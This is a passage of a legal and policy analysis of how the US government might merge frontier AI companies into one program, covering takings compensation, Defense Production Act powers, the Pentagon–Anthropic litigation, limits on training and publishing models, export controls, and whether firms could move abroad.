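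The AI companies would cost much more. Anthropic's valuation has reportedly risen above $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation, and investors have paid more since. Even at that older valuation, the two companies together would cost $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of what the federal government spent in fiscal 2025. Borrowing that much at 4% would cost the Treasury $56 billion a year in interest. Google's and Meta's frontier teams and xAI would add to the total.

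A judge might award less than the published valuations, because these apply the price of the newest shares, which often carry special rights, to all shares. But even with a 10% discount, the government would owe more than $1.2 trillion.

The government would have to pay even if it tried to save money by taking only the researchers' weights, code and unpublished methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. If the agency disclosed data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, or used them to assess a competitor's product, the company could claim compensation. It could not claim compensation for data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it then knew how the agency might use them.

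An AI licensing law could exploit this distinction by stating that the merged program may use whatever applicants submit. The Supreme Court limited that approach in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers. The Court ruled that selling an ordinary product is not a special government benefit for which the seller has to give up property. A startup would argue that training a model is an ordinary business. The government would compare it to selling pesticides, which the Court in *Horne* described as hazardous and heavily regulated.

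Taking the models might also require the government to pay for the business that depends on them. During World War II, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the lost value of the laundry's customer base as well as for use of the plant, because the owner couldn't serve those customers while the Army had it. If the program took Claude but not the rest of Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that it was also owed the lost value of its customer base.

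Congress wouldn't need to settle the price before the merger began. In 1973 it passed a law to combine Penn Central and several other bankrupt railroads into a new company, Conrail. The owners objected that they might be paid too little, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974 because they could sue the government for any shortfall. Conrail started running trains in 1976, and the government didn't settle with Penn Central until more than four years later, for about $2.1 billion. Conrail is the closest American precedent for merging an industry by statute, though the railroads were losing money and the AI companies' shareholders would have much more money at stake.

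### Reserving compute through the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act might achieve some of the same results without a takeover. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders, if he considers the work necessary or appropriate for national defense. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A cloud company that received a priority order for 100,000 chips would have to provide them even if it had promised them to a startup.

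The proposal to reserve nearly all frontier compute for one project depends on a literal reading of these powers. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that people disagree about whether it is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Priority orders would be an expensive way to keep chips from outside competitors, because the government has to pay for what it orders. It would have to order nearly every chip on the market, since a startup needs only 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, renting a million H100s for a year would cost $17.5 billion, far less than Anthropic's valuation. Renting the whole world stock of 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted would cost about $275 billion a year, and many of those chips are abroad. Officials would also struggle to justify a defense order for chips that the program left idle.

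An allocation order could deny chips to outsiders without the government renting them. But the Act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The government's lawyers might reply that this limit applies only to materials and that cloud computing is a service. They would still have to explain why national defense required taking chips from a startup but not from advertising companies.

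A startup that lost its chips this way might get nothing. During World War I, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued for compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the paper company won because it had a property right to the water that the government diverted to make electricity. A startup that leased its own data center would therefore have a better claim than one that rented computing time.

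The criminal penalty for disobeying the Act is light, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk much larger fines for contempt.

The Defense Production Act appears to be in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of a temporary funding law (2026) moved the Act's expiry to that date from 30 September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the funding law was signed in early September. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing money under the Act to energy projects in late October. Congress has usually renewed the Act, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research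 Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a pending bill that would extend it for five years.

Congress has exempted a few provisions of the Defense Production Act from its expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. President Trump used the Act this way to let munitions companies work together, Defense Daily reports in *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Arranging this took nine months. AI companies could pool their safety research or training plans under a similar agreement. That would let willing companies cooperate more closely but would give the government no power over a startup that refused to join.

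With AI developers, presidents have so far used the Defense Production Act only to obtain information. The Cairo Review notes that Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act to make developers share safety-test results. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it for more than obtaining information.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make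 it provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this meeting and points out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Because Hegseth didn't use the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether the government can use the Act to force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms.

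Anthropic brought two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in the law at issue in that case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. But she rejected a claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

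The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The second law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked, according to the National Law Review.

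The Pentagon's supporters argue that it has to know whether a system will work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and nobody disputes that it may do so. But it doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Anthropic in their civilian work.

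On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

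The part of Hegseth's order that Lin struck down would have been the most useful against an outsider. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all do business with the Pentagon, so if the government could make defense contractors cut off a startup completely, it could deprive the startup of chips and cloud computing without passing a law. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is much narrower. It keeps Anthropic's products out of defense work but leaves the company free to train models and sell them elsewhere, which it has done very profitably.

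### Forbidding new developers

Congress almost certainly has the power to ban private frontier training. The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets it regulate economic activity that substantially affects trade between states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let it ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical use. A ban on training runs that use thousands of imported chips would be much easier to justify, even if the developer never sells the model.

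Congress could also invoke its war powers, which can outlast the fighting. It passed a wartime ban on selling liquor ten days after the armistice of November 1918, supposedly to conserve resources while the army demobilized. A year later, the Supreme Court upheld the ban and ruled that the government did not have to compensate distillers, because the law had given them months to sell their stock.

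The government might owe little compensation if it banned companies from training large models, unlike if it took them over. In 1942 federal officials closed most of the country's gold mines to free workers and equipment for more important mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A startup forbidden to train large models would also keep its chips and could rent them out for other work. It would have a stronger claim to compensation if the law made it hand the chips to the merged program.

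A startup could instead argue that the ban violated its right to due process, which protects people against arbitrary laws. Courts rarely accept this argument against economic regulation, because they ask only whether a law is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. Preventing a dangerous race would probably qualify as a legitimate purpose, but protecting a favored business might not. In 2013, monks who made wooden caskets persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a Louisiana rule that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. Other appeals courts have upheld similar protection for established businesses. Congress could reduce the risk by explaining in the statute why additional developers would be dangerous, instead of citing the program's need for revenue.

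The choice of who grants the licenses could cause more trouble. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that let Amtrak, the government-controlled passenger railroad, help write performance rules that also affected the freight railroads whose tracks it used. The court held that due process forbids a self-interested company from regulating its competitors. If the merged program sold its models and also decided which startups could train their own, this case would give a startup a strong argument against the arrangement. A separate licensing agency would avoid most of the problem.

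A law that banned companies by name would also face the objection that it is a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. But courts distinguish punishment from prevention. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected an attainder claim from Kaspersky, a Russian software company whose products Congress had barred from federal systems, and in 2024 it rejected one from TikTok. A general rule based on compute or spending would avoid the issue.

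Congress could leave many details to an agency. The courts allow this if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and they have not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. In June 2025 the Supreme Court again upheld a broad delegation, which let the Federal Communications Commission set charges that subsidize phone and internet service. A law telling a licensing agency to protect national security and prevent specified catastrophes would probably meet this standard.

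It is less clear whether a president could impose a ban under existing laws. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a new power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing the electricity industry away from coal under a vague provision of the Clean Air Act. A nationwide ban on frontier training could fail for the same reason if it relied on the Defense Production Act's general references to allocating services and facilities.

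In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs, and the Court held that the power to regulate did not include the power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, while the three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

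The split leaves room for argument about AI. A president would present a training ban as a matter of national security, where some justices want to give presidents more freedom. But a ban on an American startup would regulate domestic business, as the rule in *West Virginia* did, and even a justice who disliked the doctrine could find that the text of an old emergency law did not authorize the ban. The emergency law also requires some foreign interest in the property it controls, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping an American-owned startup that had already bought its chips.

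### Forbidding publication

If the government banned publishing model weights, courts would have to decide whether publishing them counts as speech under the First Amendment and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to stop it.

The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the license requirement was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The withdrawn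 ruling has no binding force.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That decision still stands, but it did not settle how far the government may restrict code because of what the code can do.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, even in the form a computer runs. But it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Under this approach, the government needs an important purpose and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. If officials object to the ideas themselves, courts apply a much stricter test that the government seldom passes.

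Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers, and an automated process set most of them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that people have no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. But researchers share weights so that others can study how models work, which looks much more like scientific communication. A model also contains a great deal of human writing in compressed form. A court could protect publication for research while allowing restrictions on weights with specific dangerous abilities.

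A narrow restriction on publishing models would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. For example, the government could ban publication of models that tests show could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. A ban on publishing the weights of all models trained with more than a set amount of compute would be harder to defend, because it would also cover harmless models. If Congress justified a ban as a way to protect the merged program's lead, the government would have to persuade a court that protecting its own monopoly was a good reason to restrict speech.

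Research papers have much stronger protection than weights because they are clearly speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused 6–3 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper on a more efficient training method would rarely meet that standard, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of work to produce anything dangerous.

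The government's best precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had figured out much of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for weapon designs applied even to his private work, which is why such information is called "born secret". Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, thought the article could help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner and ordered the magazine not to print it. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because those papers were historical rather than technical, and partly because Congress had expressly authorized orders like his.

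While an appeal of Warren's decision was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

A born-secret law for AI would be even harder to defend. Hydrogen bombs have no civilian use, but the same training method can improve both a weapons program and a translation service. Thousands of people work on language models, and foreign researchers could discover and publish the same methods. It would also be difficult to define in advance what was secret, and a law covering every improvement in AI training would apply to much of computer science.

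Courts might uphold a short delay before publication, though they would strike down a permanent ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it lacked safeguards. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a showing, and bear the burden of proof. Congress could write the same safeguards into a law that held back new weights for 30 days while the government tested them. To block a release for longer, officials would have to convince a judge that the particular model was dangerous.

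### Acting by statute or by order

A president can revoke his predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. A merger that took years to complete would therefore need legislation, even if an order could start it. Only Congress can create new crimes, such as training AI models without a license, or appropriate the money to buy the companies. It can also override California's ban on non-compete clauses, which an executive order could not do alone.

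A statute would be more likely to survive in court, too. Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case stressed that Congress had not authorized the government to stop publication, and Judge Warren relied on a law that did authorize this for nuclear secrets. Clear legislation would also answer the major questions objection. But it would not remove the duty to pay compensation or override the First Amendment.

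Congress could make disputes faster to resolve, perhaps by sending every challenge to one court and setting a deadline for its decision. Without a quick ruling, an order can have its intended effect before a court strikes it down. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation almost seven months after Hegseth made it. In April it had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's needs in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a court treated an outside developer the same way, the merged program could complete two 100-day training runs before the court decided whether the order against its competitor was legal.

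Courts have not decided whether training a model is protected speech. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information counts as speech. In 1983, it struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A startup could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs paper and ink, and that a special ban on using them to train language models burdens what it can later publish. The government would reply that a compute limit regulates an industrial process, regardless of the resulting model's output. A court that accepted this reply could uphold a training ban without deciding whether weights are speech.

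No court has considered a federal monopoly quite like the merged program. Congress reserves the delivery of most letters to the Postal Service, and it once reserved nuclear energy to the government, but neither monopoly controlled a technology that people use to write and do research. The government would probably defend a training ban by arguing that private models are dangerous. A judge might then ask why a model too dangerous for a private company to build was safe enough for the program to build, and the answer would depend on how carefully Congress had regulated the program.

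## Could firms move abroad, and could American law follow them?

A ban on private frontier training would be easiest to enforce inside the United States, so developers who wanted to stay independent would consider moving abroad. They could move people and money fairly easily. They could copy weights within hours, though the government could forbid it just as quickly. Chips would be the hardest to move or replace, and American control of the chip supply extends to many places where American courts have little power.

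### What a company could take along

An outsider could already have a large AI operation abroad, as Alphabet does in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. An American company could also move abroad before or after the merger, or Americans could found a new company in another country.

| Outsider | People | Money | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing foreign subsidiary | A working team | The parent's, until it finds other investors | Any copies on local servers | Any in the country, though the parent may own them |
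| Company that moves before the merger | Employees willing to relocate | Nearly all of it | All, unless the government forbids the transfer | Few |
| Company that moves after the merger | Employees who refused to join | Any compensation its owners received | None lawfully, except open weights | None from the old company |
| New company that Americans found abroad | Whoever it can recruit | New investment | Open weights | What it can buy or rent |

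No general law now stops an AI company from moving its headquarters to London or Paris. But a move on paper would change little. For tax purposes, a company remains American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, and its engineers and data centers would stay put until it moved them too. Its home government might also object. Manus, an AI startup, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the company complied with Chinese export controls.

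After a merger, the program would own the companies' weights, and taking a copy would be theft. But the former owners could invest some of their compensation in laboratories abroad. These already include Ineffable Intelligence in London and AMI Labs, which has its headquarters in Paris.

### Controls on chips and know-how

The main American tool is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply to goods, software and technology more than to companies. An American product remains subject to them after it leaves the country, so a British data center may need a BIS license to resell its Nvidia chips to a buyer in another country.

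The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to some goods made abroad. If a manufacturer uses specified American technology, software or equipment, its product can require an American license even if no part of it has ever been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Nvidia designs them in California and the factories use American tools. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips Huawei designed, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

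These controls currently mostly don't affect close allies. Before November 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or a similar country, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Neither Britain nor France was on the list. BIS has since added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. An American company with a data center in Singapore would therefore lose its exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

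Export controls can also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS has no general control on methods of training language models, so an American engineer can explain most of them to colleagues in London without a license. BIS could create such a control, but it could hardly stop engineers from sharing what they remember.

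### The changing controls on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and had its own foreign direct product rule for weights produced abroad. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that certain allies were exempt, so the rule would have done little to stop a firm from moving to a friendly country. Britain was among the 18 countries that received the best terms.

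On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed the weights control and the related foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 because of export controls that did not depend on the Diffusion Rule. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026).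 It required a license for access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company withdrew the models from American customers too, because it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice.

Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on one model, Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

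The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The letter also applied to Canadians, although it relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

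Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends prompts to a model never receives its underlying technology, but someone with access to the weights probably does. A similar letter ordering a company not to copy its weights to London would therefore have a better chance in court, though it would have to arrive before the company made the copy. Weights already published would probably be exempt, since the regulations exclude widely disseminated software.

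### Renting American chips in other countries

Companies can rent chips instead of buying them, so a BIS rule of November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia and other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

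The rule would not stop an American who founded a company in London from renting 30,000 chips in Amsterdam, because neither Britain nor the Netherlands is a restricted country. BIS could change that by replacing the list of restricted countries with a ban on renting to unlicensed frontier developers. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and it counts linked sites together so that operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work. It can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that imported its chips lawfully needs a new authorization if it starts supplying a restricted customer.

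Whether Congress has given BIS this power is unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but it has not become law. When senators introduced their version in December 2025, a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require licenses for remote access. A foreign data center challenging the rule would cite that statement.

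### Following people and money

American law can also apply to people abroad because they are US citizens. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld a fine on an American living in Paris who had ignored a summons to testify in the United States. Congress could probably make it a crime for US citizens to help train an unlicensed frontier model in any country.

BIS already restricts some work abroad. Its October 2022 rules on advanced chips limited what "US persons" could do to support Chinese chipmaking, even when no American product was involved (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). "US persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and companies organized under American law. A year later BIS revised the limits to avoid unduly hindering Americans who work for companies from closely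 allied countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The statute behind these rules allows such limits only for listed activities, such as work on weapons of mass destruction and support for foreign military or intelligence services. Working for an ordinary AI company in Paris wouldn't be a listed activity, so Congress would have to expand the list. Even then, the limits would not apply to the company's French employees.

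Outbound investment rules restrict where Americans can invest. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10^25 FLOP, and required them to report some investments in companies whose models use less. Congress gave these controls a statutory basis in December 2025. They don't cover Britain or France. Even if Congress extended them there, a laboratory in either country could still raise money from Gulf governments or European investors.

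Sanctions are broader because the Treasury can freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks often refuse the company's business too, because they need access to dollars. Being from an allied country is no protection, since in 2025 the United States sanctioned International Criminal Court judges from allied countries. But the president would have to declare an emergency over a threat from abroad. The emergency powers law also protects the exchange of "informational materials", a term that plausibly describes a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

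### Where American law stops

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The presumption guides how courts read statutes but doesn't limit what Congress may enact. In 2016, for example, an appeals court ruled that a warrant under a 1986 law could not make Microsoft produce emails it stored in Dublin. Congress amended the law in 2018, and American providers must now produce data under their control wherever they store it.

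A merger statute could include similar language, but an American judge can enforce it only against people and property within reach. Microsoft complied with American warrants because it had executives and assets in the United States. A startup with no American assets, staff or customers could ignore an American judgment as long as its host country let it.

Host governments can also pass laws, called blocking statutes, that forbid companies to comply with American law. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets a minister prohibit companies in Britain from complying with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. The European Union's 1996 statute applies only to the American laws on its list, so the EU would have to add a merger law to that list.

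Blocking statutes often fail when a company needs the American market more than it fears a fine at home. In 2018 the EU updated its blocking statute to protect European trade with Iran from renewed American sanctions. The French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project anyway, because it depended on American banks and shareholders.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The United States has tried to control its companies' European subsidiaries before. In the early 1980s, western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses.

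European governments told the companies to fulfill their contracts. Britain used its 1980 Act to order four companies, including the Scottish turbine maker John Brown, not to comply with the American ban. In August the French government requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, which belonged to a Texas company and had made compressors for the pipeline, and Dresser-France shipped them. A Dutch court then ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to deliver seismic equipment, because American ownership didn't give the United States authority over a Dutch company's sales.

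Washington barred American exports to the companies that had shipped, but soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment. Dresser also cut off its French subsidiary's access to technical data on a computer in Pittsburgh, which made it hard for the subsidiary to compete for new work. On 13 November Reagan lifted the restrictions, citing an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union. France denied that it had joined any such agreement.

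The allies won because they controlled the factories and the workers, and much of the equipment was already in Europe. General Electric had shipped just over 20 sets of turbine rotors before the ban, and a French company had a license to make more. Washington would be in a stronger position in a similar dispute over AI, because nobody in Europe could make a substitute for Nvidia's chips today. The locked computer in Pittsburgh is a closer parallel to AI than the turbines are, since a modern subsidiary may keep nearly all its code and models on servers that its parent controls.

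### An order to a London subsidiary

If Congress passed a merger law and the program ordered Alphabet to hand over the London operation's weights and staff, the weights would be easier to obtain than the staff. Google trains its largest models in its own data centers, many of them in the United States, so Alphabet could probably supply a copy without asking anyone in London. If the only copy were on a British server, an American court could order Alphabet to retrieve it and fine the company until it complied.

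Britain could respond under its National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers review transfers of companies and of assets, including information and techniques with economic value. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government could also forbid the London subsidiary to transfer weights or code, with penalties of up to five years in prison and 5% of worldwide turnover. That would put Alphabet under contradictory orders, as Dresser was, but it would not affect copies already in America.

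Taking ownership of the subsidiary would require more cooperation. English law treats the shares of a British company as property in Britain, and English courts don't enforce a foreign government's seizure of property there. The program could avoid this problem by taking over the American company that held the shares. In *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986), Britain's highest court accepted the results of a similar takeover, Spain's nationalization of a business group with a subsidiary in Britain. But a change of control over an AI company would probably require approval under the 2021 Act, and a transfer made without required approval would be void in British law. Ministers could approve it on condition that the research stayed in London.

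Each employee would have to consent. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), the same court held that a merger could not transfer a miner to a new employer without his agreement. British employment law now transfers contracts automatically when a business changes hands, but employees can still refuse the transfer. Those who agreed to work for the program might not get an American visa or security clearance.

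Each government could therefore withhold something the other needed. Washington could keep the weights, the shared code and access to Google's chips. London could keep most of the researchers and any local hardware, and refuse to approve the sale. If neither gave way, the program would have the models, but much of the team that built them would stay in Britain, free to work for someone else once any non-compete agreements expired. The team could start again from open weights, but its progress would depend on the chips it could get.

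### Chips in place of legal reach

Most frontier computing is in the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI supercomputers, about 75% of the performance was there, 15% was in China and about 10% was elsewhere. These shares are rough because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. If 10% of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch counted are outside both countries, those 1.6 million could still support about 54 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

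Few of those chips would be available to an outsider, since American cloud companies own many of them and most have other users. The table lists three large sites in other countries and how long each would take to complete a run at the chip speeds used earlier, assuming the whole site works on one model.

| Site | Chips | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 53 days | 531 days |
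| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 12 days | 121 days |
| Planned first stage of Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | About 100,000 Blackwell chips (estimated from 200 MW) | About 1 day | 12 days |

Isambard-AI and JUPITER are public research machines, so a firm outside the program could use them for a frontier training run only with government support. The site in Abu Dhabi is a commercial project with OpenAI as a partner, and BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless every company involved is preapproved. The US government would have much more influence over a developer there than over one using a supercomputer that Germany already owns.

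Chip controls work best against a new company that still has to buy chips. If BIS refused licenses for sales to unlicensed developers everywhere, a startup abroad could hardly obtain 29,000 H100s or their equivalent from Nvidia. American rules would also apply to chips it designed itself, because the factories that could make them use American equipment. Huawei's chips are the main alternative, but they are scarce. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere might violate American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

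Refusing new sales does little about chips that are already abroad. BIS can forbid a foreign data center from renting them to a particular customer, but the strongest penalty it can impose without the host country's help is to cut off future supplies. That would deter a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but might not deter a government that already owns enough hardware and has decided to protect a developer.

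Old chips would become less useful for competing with the program. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. If the 10% of that stock outside the United States and China stopped growing while the rest kept growing at that rate, its share would fall to about 1% in two years. A chip embargo could therefore keep a developer abroad from catching up with the program for several years. But because training methods keep improving, the developer could still eventually reach a capability that had worried Congress when it passed the ban.

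## How would allied governments respond?

An outsider in an allied country would have a better chance of competing if its government gave it money, chips and legal protection. After an American merger, that government could join the program, buy guaranteed access to the program's models, or build a rival. It could also resist by withholding equipment and talent or by turning to Chinese open-weight models. It could combine these options, for example by financing a rival mainly to get better terms for joining.

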